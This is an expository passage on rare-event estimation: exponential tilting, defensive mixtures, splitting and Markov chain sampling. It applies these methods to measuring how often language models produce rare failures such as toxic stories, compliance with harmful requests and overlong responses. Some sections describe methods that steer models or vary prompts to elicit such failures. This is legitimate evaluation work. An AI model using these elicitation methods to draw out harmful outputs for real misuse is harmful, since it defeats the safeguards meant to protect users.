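The three rules give different results when a proxy guides the tilt. The table below uses the earlier case, where failure means a true score of at least 5 and the proxy is a standard normal score with correlation ρ to the true score. Each cell gives the relative second moment, with the chosen β in brackets. Plain sampling has a relative second moment of 3.5 million.

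| Correlation ρ | Proxy mean set to 5 | Cross-entropy | Minimum second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 (β = 5) | 6.7 (β = 5.19) | 6.6 (β = 5.10) |
| 0.9 | 920 (β = 5) | 630 (β = 4.67) | 430 (β = 3.87) |
| 0.7 | 8.3 million (β = 5) | 150,000 (β = 3.63) | 46,000 (β = 2.38) |

When the correlation is 0.7, tilting the proxy to the failure threshold is worse than plain sampling, while the best tilt strength is 76 times better. The cross-entropy rule does better than tilting to the threshold because it tilts the proxy's mean only to 3.63, the mean score among failures. It still tilts too strongly because it minimizes the average logarithm of the weight, which is less affected than the second moment by failures with very low proxy scores.

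Finding the best strength for a proxy is hard. Given samples from a tilt of strength β, one can estimate the second moment at another strength β′ by averaging w_β(x)w_β′(x) over all samples, counting non-failures as zero. But a pilot run is likely to miss the failures with the largest weights, so choosing a strength this way tends to give a tilt that is too strong. *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* (2023) reports that its numerical examples usually had an error-minimising strength, but describes finding it for arbitrary expectations as an unsolved problem.

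### Tilting too little or too much

The next table shows the cost of missing the target in the normal example, where the same score defines failure and guides the tilt.

| Tilt strength β | Probability of failure under the tilt | Relative variance | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 350 million |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 11 | 1,100 |
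| 5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 570 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 9.0 | 900 |
| 7.5 | 0.994 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 1.2 million | 120 million |

Beyond β ≈ 10.2, tilting is worse than plain sampling. A simple formula reproduces the table closely:

relative second moment ≈ [67/(5 + β)] · exp((β − 5)²/2)

This follows from a theorem in *Uniformly Efficient Importance Sampling for the Tail Distribution of Sums* (Glasserman and Juneja, 2008) about averages of n independent terms with light tails. The relative variance grows only like √n when the tilted mean matches the threshold, and exponentially in n otherwise. The exponential growth rate can be read from a plot of the least divergence per term needed to reach each mean. It is the height of the curve at the threshold above the tangent drawn at the tilted mean. For normal terms the curve is a parabola, which gives the squared error in the exponent above.

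Only the matched tilt is logarithmically efficient. For a normal score with β = ca, the ratio ln(second moment)/ln p approaches 2 − (c − 1)² as the threshold a grows. An efficient estimator has a limit of 2, which requires c = 1. The limit is 1.75 at half the correct strength (c = 1/2) and 1 at twice the correct strength (c = 2), the same as for plain sampling.

The variance treats the two kinds of error almost alike, but with too few samples, as noted earlier, a weak tilt usually returns zero and a strong one gives a positive estimate that is too low. Choi and Glynn work out how many samples each tilt needs. In the normal example, their theory puts the number at roughly exp((β − 5)²/2), ignoring slower-growing factors. Once a weak tilt produces failures, the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. (The informal derivation in their paper gives a different limit here, but their formal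 theorem gives the correct one.)

A run with a strong tilt produces only failures that score above about β − √(2 ln N), so it needs enough samples to lower this limit to 5. Choi and Glynn confirmed both patterns in simulations of averages of normally distributed terms with a threshold of 0.8. The estimates settled at about the predicted sample size for each tilt.

An analyst who is unsure of β should therefore lean towards the weaker tilt. It takes a similar amount of sampling, and if a run produces no failures, the analyst can easily see that it is unfinished.

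### Reaching the target in stages

For a real score, ψ′ is unknown and samples from P contain few high scores, so the mean under a strong tilt cannot be read from them. A staged algorithm gets there through a series of small tilts. Suppose that we have N samples from P_β. Weighting each by exp(δS) makes them represent P_(β+δ), with an estimated mean score of

Σ S exp(δS) / Σ exp(δS)

As δ grows, the effective sample size falls, because a few high-scoring samples take more of the weight. The algorithm repeats four steps, starting at β = 0:

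1. Use bisection to find the δ at which the effective sample size is N/2.
2. If the weighted mean at this δ would exceed a, reduce δ until the mean equals a. This is the last stage.
3. Resample N outputs with replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(δS), and add δ to β.
4. Run several steps of a Markov chain that leaves the new P_β unchanged, so that duplicate outputs move apart.

The fourth step is essential because resampling only copies outputs and so can never produce a score above the highest one already present. Among 1,000 samples from a standard normal distribution, the highest score is usually a little over 3.

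For a normal score, reweighting by δ leaves an effective sample size of about N exp(−δ²). This is N/2 when δ = √(ln 2), or about 0.83, so six steps reach β = 5. More generally, the first-order estimate of the step is 0.83 divided by the standard deviation of the tilted scores, so steps are longer where the scores are less spread out. The fraction one half is a convention, and a larger fraction gives shorter, safer steps but more of them.

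The same samples also give ψ(β) for the final weights, using the stage-by-stage averages from the previous section. In the normal example, each average has a relative variance of 1/N, which adds up to 6/N over all six stages. About 600 independent samples per stage, or 3,600 in total, are therefore enough to estimate M(5) to within 10%. In practice more are needed, because samples from a Markov chain are correlated.

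### How far a fixed sample can be tilted

Sometimes it is only possible to reweight an existing set of outputs, without generating new ones. Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions*, determine how strong a tilt such a sample can represent. Their central quantity is

M(2β)/M(β)²

which is approximately N divided by the effective sample size. Call it the loss factor. For continuous scores and a fixed tilt, they show that the largest gap between the true and estimated cumulative distributions is typically proportional to the square root of the loss factor divided by N.

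They then let both the tilt and the sample size N grow. If N grows faster than the loss factor, the reweighted sample converges to the tilted distribution. For bounded scores with a regular tail near the maximum, they also cover the other two cases. If N grows more slowly than the loss factor, the weight concentrates on the largest score in the sample. If N grows in proportion to the loss factor, the result stays random because it depends on the values of the few highest scores.

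For these bounded scores, the loss factor grows only like a power of β. A strong tilt concentrates on scores within about 1/β of the maximum, so the sample needs many such scores. If the score is uniform between 0 and 1, the loss factor approaches β/2. At β = 50 it is 25, so 10,000 samples have an effective size of 400. The power depends on how thinly P covers the top of the range. For a Beta(2, 5) score, which Iyer and colleagues use in their simulations, the loss factor grows like β⁵. At β = 50 it is about 16,000, which exceeds the 10,000 samples.

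Unbounded scores are harder to handle. For a standard normal score, the loss factor is exp(β²), so a million samples have an effective size of about 120 at β = 3 and less than 1 at β = 4. β = 5 would require far more than e²⁵ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁰ samples. For an exponential score, the loss factor becomes infinite at half the largest allowed β, where tilting has only doubled the mean score. Iyer and colleagues note that their criterion cannot measure accuracy beyond that point.

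The contrast between polynomial and exponential growth is in terms of tilt strength, and it can make bounded scores look more favourable than they are. For a uniform score, β = 50 moves the mean to 0.98, a level that one ordinary draw in 50 exceeds. A sample large enough to support this tilt therefore already contains many scores above that level. Reweighting a fixed sample from P also cannot improve an estimate of p, because undoing the tilt gives every draw equal weight again and the estimate is the observed fraction of failures. Reweighting can still help to choose the first steps of a staged run.

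A different estimator applied to the same sample would not remove this limit, so stronger tilts require new samples. Mandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed tilt of bounded data, no other estimator has an asymptotically lower worst-case error.

### Other stopping rules

Instead of targeting a mean, some applications increase β until the divergence from P, K(β), reaches a budget. In the normal example, a budget of 12.5 nats gives β = 5. The budget controls how unusual the outputs become, but it does not depend on the threshold. The same 12.5 nats would be far too few for a threshold of 10 and too many for a threshold of 2.

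Another rule increases β until a chosen fraction r of samples fail. The failure rate is easy to monitor, and the rule works well when the score defines failure. In the normal example, a 10% failure rate gives β = 3.72 and a relative variance of 16, while a 90% rate gives β = 6.28 and a relative variance of 12. Any rate between these gives a relative variance at most about three times the minimum. But when the score is only a proxy for failure, the rule can be much worse than plain sampling. At a correlation of 0.7, making half the samples fail requires β = 7.14, which gives a relative second moment of about 1.3 trillion, or 380,000 times that of plain sampling.

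When the score defines failure, a cap on the weights guarantees that the relative second moment is at most the cap divided by p. In the normal example, a cap of 10⁻⁵ limits it to 35. The weakest tilt that meets this cap has β = 3.6, which is useful when stronger tilts are harder to sample. Minimizing the cap gives the same tilt as mean matching.

The same method works for proposals other than exponential tilts. *A Fast Simulation Method for the Sum of Subexponential Distributions* (2014) uses hazard rate twisting, another family of proposals. It finds the largest possible weight of a sample in the rare event, then chooses the parameter that minimises the resulting bound on the second moment.

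### One strength for many thresholds or prompts

A single run can estimate the failure probability at several thresholds, since only the indicator 1_F changes with the threshold. Glasserman and Juneja give the example of credit risk, where a lender needs the probabilities of a range of losses. They find the strength that minimizes the worst-case exponential penalty over thresholds from a₁ to a₂. This strength equals the slope of the line joining the points at a₁ and a₂ on the divergence curve described above. For a standard normal score, it is the midpoint (a₁ + a₂)/2.

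A tilt of 5 suits thresholds from 3 to 7. Its relative variance is 24 at a threshold of 3 and 77 at a threshold of 7, compared with 3.4 and 8.1 for tilts matched to those thresholds. About 7,700 samples are enough for a 10% relative error anywhere in the range, although the probabilities run from 1 in 741 to about 1 in 800 billion. Efficiency falls quickly as the range widens, but Glasserman and Juneja show that mixing enough different tilts restores it at every threshold.

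Sharing one β across prompts is riskier, because each prompt has its own score distribution. For a normal score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the matched strength is (a − μ)/σ². Suppose one prompt gives the standard normal score of the running example and another gives a score with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The matched strength is 5 for the first prompt and 1.25 for the second. If β = 5 were used for both, the second prompt's mean score would be 20 and its relative variance would be about 2.6 trillion, compared with 160 under plain sampling, where its failure probability is 0.6%. Sharing a target mean and letting β vary avoids this error.

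Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular rare token in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They write the tilt as exp(S/T), where T is a temperature, so β = 1/T. They tried nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5 on 100 tokens that were less rare than the test tokens. For each combination of input distribution, model size and method, they chose one temperature and used it for all the test tokens. Estimates for less rare events can be checked against known probabilities, but tuning on these events may select too weak a tilt for the rarest ones, since the matched strength rises with the threshold.

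## Events that a single tilt does not cover

For some failure events, no tilt strength works well. Suppose that in the normal example a score of −5.5 or less counts as a failure, as does a score of 5 or more. The failure probability is then 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, and the low scores account for about 6% of it. A tilt of β = 5 moves the bell curve away from the low scores, so only about one tilted sample in 2 × 10²⁵ scores −5.5 or less. Such a sample would have a weight of at least e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

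In practice, a run of 10,000 samples will contain no lower failures. Its weights look as stable as in the one-sided problem, and its reported relative standard error is about 2.4%, but its estimate is typically about 6% too low. If one lower failure did appear, the estimated failure probability would exceed 10¹³. Averaged over all possible runs, these huge estimates offset the 6% shortfall, so the estimator is unbiased, but its relative variance is 2.4 × 10²³, compared with 3.3 million for plain sampling. Weakening the tilt helps little, since even the best strength, about 0.24, requires just over half as many samples as plain sampling.

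### When tilting is worse than plain sampling

The advice from large deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, is to centre the tilt on the most likely failure. Glasserman and Wang (1997) prove in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that this can perform very badly. In their examples, each rare event can happen in more than one way, and the variance of the tilted estimate falls more slowly than that of plain sampling, rises as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite.

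The two-sided example reproduces the first two problems. With thresholds a and −ca (for c > 1) and a tilt of β = a, the lower failures add roughly exp(a² − (c − 1)²a²/2) to the second moment. The second moment of plain sampling falls like exp(−a²/2). If c is below about 2.41, the added term grows as failures become rarer. If c is between about 2.41 and 2.73, it shrinks, but more slowly than plain sampling's second moment. The tilt is logarithmically efficient only if c is at least 3.

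*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric condition for Gaussian inputs: of all the failures, the likeliest must also be the closest to its own mirror image. Here the likeliest failure is 5 and its mirror image is −5, a distance of 10, so the lower failures must start beyond −15 to be farther from −5 than 5 is.

The variance can be infinite only if the lower tail is heavier than a normal distribution's. For example, if the probability of very low scores falls like exp(−|s|/2), the mean of exp(−βS) over the lower failures is infinite for every β ≥ 1/2, no matter how low the threshold for those failures is.

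The variance can also exaggerate the danger, as with the low-scoring failures earlier. A lower threshold of −15 adds failures with a total probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, which no run will encounter, yet they double the second moment. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore propose a different standard in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. Like Chatterjee and Diaconis, they ask for an estimate that is close to p with high probability, but they also require that the sample size not grow exponentially as failures become rarer. Under standard large-deviation assumptions, they prove that a tilt centred on the likeliest failure meets this standard if there is only one such point.

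The result of Bai, Huang and colleagues concerns the limit of very rare events. With thresholds of 10 and −11, a typical run misses 0.0025% of the failure probability, compared with 6% at 5 and −5.5. At 5 and −5, where the two sides are equally likely, it misses half. They warn of underestimation and consider the variance criteria safer when finding every important region is feasible.

### Failures that require many conditions at once

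A failure event with a single likeliest point can still defeat the tilt if the failure requires many conditions together. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study a Gaussian vector with d coordinates, where failure means that every coordinate reaches its threshold. The failure region is an infinite box, and the tilt moves the mean to its corner. If the coordinates are independent standard normals with a common threshold t, and Z is a standard normal variable, then

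relative second moment = [exp(t²) P(Z ≥ 2t) / P(Z ≥ t)²]^d

At t = 5 the bracket equals 6.7, as in the one-dimensional example, so the relative second moment for ten coordinates is about 180 million. For large t the bracket is close to 1.25t, and the relative second moment grows like tᵈ. Because this growth is polynomial in t, the tilt remains logarithmically efficient for any fixed d, even when it needs an impractical number of samples.

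Bai, Dieker and Lam prove the same rate for correlated coordinates. Their theorem requires only that each threshold exceed its coordinate's mean, but the proof works only if the corner is also the most likely failure point. With a correlation of 0.9 and thresholds of 1 and 5, for example, the most likely failure point is (4.5, 5), while the corner is (1, 5).

The next table isolates the effect of dimension by keeping p at 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and spreading it over more coordinates.

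| Coordinates | Threshold for each | Failures among tilted samples | Relative second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 in 2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 1 in 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1 in 32 | 250 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1 in 1 million | 1.1 million |

With 20 coordinates, plain sampling has a relative second moment of 3.5 million, and the tilt only reduces it to about a third of that. Each tilted coordinate reaches its threshold half the time, so all d of them do so with probability 2⁻ᵈ. As the number of coordinates grows at a fixed low threshold, the relative second moment grows exponentially and logarithmic efficiency fails. Some of this loss comes from centring the tilt on the corner. Moving each of the 20 means to 0.65 instead of 0.07 lowers the relative second moment to about 15,000, but it still grows exponentially with d.

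### The shape of the failure boundary

Even with one failure region and one most likely failure, the tilt slowly loses efficiency as failures become rarer. Li and colleagues consider a vector of independent Gaussian inputs with variance ε and a score that depends smoothly on them. As ε shrinks, failures become rarer and concentrate near the failing input closest to the origin, which physicists call the instanton. The standard tilt shifts the mean of the inputs to that point. The relative standard error of a single sample then grows like ε^(−1/4), so the number of samples needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows like ε^(−1/2). For a single normal score, the effective threshold is proportional to 1/√ε, so the number of samples grows in proportion to the threshold. This is the same growth that raised the relative second moment from 6.7 to 12.7 when the threshold doubled.

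The cause is the same overshoot as in the normal example. Most of the failure probability lies in a layer of thickness proportional to ε. The shifted Gaussian spreads its samples over a distance proportional to √ε, so only a fraction of order √ε lands in that layer.

Curvature in the boundary further increases the number of samples needed. Let κ describe how the boundary bends in one direction at the instanton, with κ = 0 for a flat boundary and κ = 1 for a sphere around the origin. The formula in the paper implies that each such direction multiplies the relative second moment by (1 − κ)/√(1 − 2κ), which is 1 when the boundary is flat and grows without limit as κ approaches 1/2. The factor also grows as the boundary bends more sharply away from the origin, where κ is negative. In a wave model that Li and colleagues test, one direction has κ ≈ −57, which gives a factor of 5.4.

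Their first remedy keeps the shifted proposal and adds a control variate, a second quantity computed from the same samples. They replace the true boundary with a quadratic approximation, so that this quantity's mean is known exactly. If the samples overestimate that mean, they have probably overestimated p too, so subtracting the error corrects the estimate. Only samples between the true and approximate boundaries still contribute much error, and the relative standard error stops growing as ε falls.

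The second remedy changes the proposal. It draws the distance past the quadratic boundary from an exponential distribution, which matches the thin layer of likely failures, and adjusts the spread along the boundary to its curvature. It also draws a small share of samples, proportional to √ε, from the other side of the boundary, because the estimate would be biased if the proposal missed any true failures there. The relative standard error then falls like ε^(1/4). Both proofs exclude samples far from the instanton.

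The wave model is a randomly forced Korteweg–de Vries equation with 2,000 random inputs, and failure means the wave exceeds a set height. The table gives the median relative standard error, over 20 runs, of an estimate from 10,000 samples. The method in the last row reduces the curvature adjustment at high noise, where the quadratic approximation is poor.

| Method | p ≈ 10⁻⁷ | p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ |
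|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 6.6% | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| Shifted mean with control variate | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Curved proposal | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Reduced curvature adjustment with control variate | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Between the last two columns, ε falls by a factor of ten and the error of the shifted mean rises by a factor of 1.70, close to the predicted 1.78. The best method needs about 450 times fewer samples than the shifted mean in the last column but only nine times fewer in the first, where the probability is closer to the probabilities of interest for deployed models. At p ≈ 1 in 2,800, the curved proposal without the reduction does worse than the shifted mean.

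Fitting a narrow normal distribution to the failures can give an estimate with infinite variance, although it looks like an easier alternative. In the one-sided normal example, failures have mean 5.19 and variance 0.033, and a normal proposal with these values has such a thin upper tail that the second moment of the estimate is infinite. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the occasional very large errors in their tests of a sampler fitted by the cross-entropy rule. Their own methods need the score's gradient and curvature with respect to continuous inputs, so they do not apply directly to discrete tokens.

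### Covering every region

The simplest fix for the two-sided example is to tilt by a better score. If severity is defined as the larger of S and −S − 0.5, failure on either side means a severity of at least 5. Tilting by severity with β = 5 gives a relative variance of 5.8, almost the same as in the one-sided problem. Sampling is then the difficult part, because a Markov chain that starts at high values of S may never reach the low ones.

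A mixture of tilts avoids that crossing. Draw half the samples with β = 5 and half with β = −5.5, and compute each weight from the density of the whole mixture:

w = P / (½P₅ + ½P₋₅.₅)

The relative variance is 10.8, so about 1,100 samples give a 10% error. Using the upward tilt for 94% of the samples lowers it to 5.7. An equal mixture of K proposals has a second moment at most K times that of the best one, because the mixture's density is at least 1/K of each proposal's. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, note that equal shares are too conservative when there are many proposals, and optimise the shares instead. The estimators that Glasserman and Wang recommend also give explicit weight to the less likely routes to failure. All of these methods require knowing where the other failures are, and Bai, Huang and colleagues point out that finding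 every failure region can take a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions.

If some failure regions may be unknown, including a share of ordinary samples limits the variance those regions can add. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, draws a fraction λ of the samples from P and the rest from the chosen proposal. The mixture's density is then at least λP everywhere, so no weight exceeds 1/λ, and the relative second moment is at most 1/λ times that of plain sampling.

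Hesterberg generally uses λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and reports a small loss of accuracy when the proposal is already good. In a test that estimated a 1% normal tail probability from 40 samples, the mean squared error in squared percentage points was 0.068 with the tilt alone, 0.075 with λ = 0.1 and 0.13 with λ = 0.5, compared with 2.475 for plain sampling.

In the two-sided example, setting λ = 0.1 reduces the relative variance of the β = 5 tilt from 2.4 × 10²³ to about 2 million. The estimate from a run of 10,000 samples is still 6% too low, because the mixture produces a failure on the lower side only once in 530 million samples on average. The base samples prevent enormous weights, but they include the failures that the tilt misses no more often than plain sampling does.

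This protection is easy to add for a language model whose proposal is another language model. For each text, the sampler picks one of the two models at random to generate it, then computes the finished text's probability under both. The same model must generate the whole text, because choosing again for each token would cap each token's factor in the weight but not the product of those factors.

### Splitting promising texts

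Splitting keeps the original distribution and changes which samples continue. The program generates part of each sample under P, copies the promising ones, and divides their probability weight among the copies. How well this works depends on how the program measures progress toward the event. *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues) shows that the intermediate stages must be consistent with the most likely path to the event, and that even well-chosen stages often fail to give logarithmic efficiency.

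The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues applies splitting to language models. It starts N texts with weight 1/N each and sorts the unfinished texts into bins at fixed checkpoints. It then draws about the same number of copies from each occupied bin, choosing texts in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies.

Suppose 2 of 100 texts look promising and form their own bin. After resampling, there are 50 copies of promising texts, each with weight 0.0004, and 50 copies of ordinary texts, each with weight 0.0196. The estimate of p is the total weight of the texts that end in failure. Because resampling preserves the expected weight of every text, the estimate is unbiased however the bins are chosen.

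Ideally, each bin would hold texts with similar chances of ending in failure. A toxicity classifier's score is not very informative for a short fragment, so Liu and colleagues first group texts by the model's internal activations and switch to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter story model, with a budget of 14,336 samples per run and a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 samples. The last column compares the variance with that of plain sampling at the same budget. The paper does not give this figure for the first two rows, so it is calculated here with the same formula.

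| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs returning zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
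| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The first two methods learn a proposal that steers the model towards failures. Plain sampling would return zero in about 84% of runs of this size, so the best weighted ensemble is far more likely to detect the failure. However, its variance is only about half that of plain sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimate from a single run is still larger than p.

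The experiment's reference value is too imprecise to show which methods are more accurate on average. That value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from about 13 failures in a million plain samples, so its relative standard error is about 28%. The paper's best weighted ensembles have relative errors between 1% and 4%, well within that uncertainty.

A second test ran Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run. The failures were not very rare, with reference probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8% in the three categories reported in the main text. Compared with the spread expected from plain sampling, the spread over five runs was about the same for disinformation, somewhat larger for hate and harassment, and less than half as large for illegal goods.

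Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure widens after sampling. Liu and colleagues set up each method for a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused the samples for a threshold of 3, where the reference probability was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The two learned proposals gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the original failures. A weighted ensemble that used activations, which requires access to the model's internals, gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. The method can also use the score alone, but that version did worse than plain sampling in the story test.

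### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's prompts and responses. RareTrap varies the prompt, and for open-weight models it always takes the most likely next token, so each prompt gives a single response. To build a prompt, it draws 200 independent, normally distributed numbers, which determine 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model, where each token has a position. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt.

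The search begins with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. Markov chains started from these 100 generate 900 new prompts whose responses are at least as severe as the least severe one kept. The process repeats until at least a tenth of the current prompts produce failures. The estimated failure probability is the share of failures among the final prompts, multiplied by 0.1 for each stage completed.

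For the severity score of the two-sided example, this procedure would take seven levels and 6,400 evaluations, with a relative error of about 24% even if the chains produced independent samples. It would not require knowing in advance where the failures lie. By the last stage, however, only about seven of the 100 retained samples would be on the lower side, and if all of them were lost by chance, the chains' short steps could not reach that side again.

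Eshra and colleagues measured how often responses ran to at least 20,000 tokens and how often they became almost entirely repetitive. Using the same surrogate for ten open-weight models, they estimated probabilities of an overlong response ranging from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of the 40 open-weight tests, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate its probability. The probability of an overlong response was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Plain sampling would find about one failure on average in the 3,700 evaluations used for the Claude estimate, and about 25 in the 1,900 used for GPT-5.4.

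In four configurations, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The paper limits its accuracy claims to the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. It also notes that ties, such as responses of equal length, can bias the factor for each stage.

The probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the chance of an overlong response was 0.545 when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.0093 when Qwen3-0.6B did. The prompts are not constructed to resemble real requests, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial ones. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons under a fixed distribution of prompts, not as failure rates in deployment.

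## Tilting language models by Markov chain sampling

For any finished text x, we can compute P(x) exp(βS(x)), which is the tilted probability P_β(x) multiplied by the unknown constant M(β). But we cannot sample from P_β directly, token by token, because the exact next-token probabilities depend on averages over every possible continuation. Instead, we can run a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each one depends only on the one before, and design it so that the distribution of its texts converges to P_β.

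The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds such a chain. From the current text x, it proposes a new text x′ and accepts it with probability

A(x→x′) = min(1, P_β(x′) g(x|x′) / [P_β(x) g(x′|x)])

where g(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. After a rejection, x counts as a sample again. M(β) appears in both tilted probabilities and cancels. To see why the rule works, multiply A by the probability of being at x and proposing x′:

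P_β(x) g(x′|x) A(x→x′) = min(P_β(x) g(x′|x), P_β(x′) g(x|x′))

The right side stays the same when x and x′ swap places. So once the texts follow P_β, moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x, and the distribution stops changing. The chain converges to P_β from any starting text if it can eventually reach every text from every other.

### Cutting a text and rewriting the end

Dorman and colleagues take their proposal from molecular simulation, where it goes by the name of transition path sampling. The algorithm cuts the current text at a random point, keeps the beginning, and has the model write a new ending. Write h for the shared beginning, e and e′ for the old and new endings, and L and L′ for the numbers of tokens in the old and new texts. If every cut point in a text is equally likely, then for a given cut

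g(x′|x) = P(e′|h)/L and g(x|x′) = P(e|h)/L′

The tilted probabilities of x and x′ are proportional to P(h)P(e|h) exp(βS(x)) and P(h)P(e′|h) exp(βS(x′)). When we put all of this into the acceptance rule, every probability that comes from the model cancels:

A(x→x′) = min(1, (L/L′) exp(β(S(x′) − S(x))))

Several cuts may lead from x to the same x′, but the moves balance for each cut separately, so they also balance in total.

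The factor L/L′ corrects for the number of cut points. If a 50-token text and a proposed 100-token text have the same score, the algorithm accepts the longer one half the time. Without the correction, the chain would sample each text in proportion to its tilted probability times its length. Dorman and colleagues fix the length at 100 tokens in their experiments, so the factor is 1.

In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues work through an example that favours hard-to-read text. The chain moves from a text scoring −3.86 to one scoring 2.26, a move the rule always accepts because the score rises. The next proposal scores 0.91 and has an acceptance probability of 0.87, which corresponds to β = 0.1. At β = 1 the probability would be 0.26.

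The rule needs only finished texts and their scores, so Dorman and colleagues argue that it also works for models available only through an API. The API would have to let the user supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

In the published algorithm, every cut keeps at least the first generated token, so that token never changes during a run. This hardly matters for the paper's main prompt, which stops partway through "rhinoceros" and leaves little doubt about the next token. With other prompts, each chain would keep whatever first token it started with. Allowing a cut before the first token fixes this.

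### Why strongly tilted chains move slowly

New endings come from the untilted model, so they usually score lower than the ones they replace. In one version of the normal example, the score is the sum of 25 independent standard normal terms, divided by 5, and each proposal keeps the terms before a cut and redraws the rest. At β = 5, the algorithm accepts 48% of proposals that redraw only the last term, about 1% of those that redraw half the terms, and one in 2,500 of those that redraw all 25. It accepts about 6% of proposals overall, and nearly all the accepted ones change only the end. The first term changes about once in 61,000 steps.

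The same difficulty arises with language models. Dorman and colleagues found that strongly tilted chains often got stuck on a single extreme text, because almost any change lowered the score. They therefore anneal the chains, raising the tilt strength in stages. This gives each stage a better starting point but does not make the later moves easier.

As a possible remedy, they suggest parallel tempering, which runs chains at several strengths and sometimes swaps their texts. A swap between texts x_i and x_j, in chains with strengths β_i and β_j, has acceptance probability

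min(1, exp((β_i − β_j)(S(x_j) − S(x_i))))

A strongly tilted chain that is stuck can then swap its text with that of a weakly tilted chain, which can change its whole text more easily. They also suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, so that a chain could change the beginning without discarding everything after it.

### Recovering the normalisers

The importance weights also require the normaliser M(β), which the chain does not give, and self-normalising the weights fails at strong tilts. Dorman and colleagues instead pool samples from many tilt strengths and estimate all the normalisers together, using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR).

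Suppose that N_k of the N pooled samples come from strength β_k. MBAR treats the pool as a sample from the mixture of all the tilts, so the weight of a text is its probability under P divided by its probability under the mixture. P(x) cancels, which leaves

w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [(N_k/N) exp(β_k S(x)) / M(β_k)]

These weights contain the unknown normalisers, but the normalisers are themselves means under P, which the same weighted pool can estimate:

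M(β_j) = mean of w(x) exp(β_j S(x)) over the pool

This gives one equation for each strength. We start from a guess, compute the right sides, put the results back into the weights, and repeat until the values settle. Including ordinary samples, for which β = 0 and M(0) = 1, fixes the overall scale. The estimate of p is then the mean of w·1_F over the pool. (The paper gives the share of each tilt in the mixture as 1/N_k, but it should be N_k/N.)

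In the normal example, suppose the pool has equal numbers of samples from β = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A score of 0 then has a weight of 3.4, compared with about 268,000 if all the samples came from β = 5. No weight can exceed 6, because one sample in six comes from P itself.

The method needs neighbouring tilts to overlap. If the samples from one group of tilts have no scores similar to those from another group, the pool contains no information about the ratio of the two groups' normalisers. Dorman and colleagues measure overlap as the probability that a sample from one tilt could have come from another, given the whole pool. They set a minimum of 0.03 between neighbours, which their tilts met.

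### Rare stories from a small model

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They used two scores. One is the log-probability of the text under the model. The other is the automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

Text with an index of 1 suits children of five or six, and text with an index of 14 suits university students. Producing university-level text counts as unwanted behaviour for a model meant to write for children. The index was capped at 15, partly because a few texts with very high values were causing the chains to get stuck.

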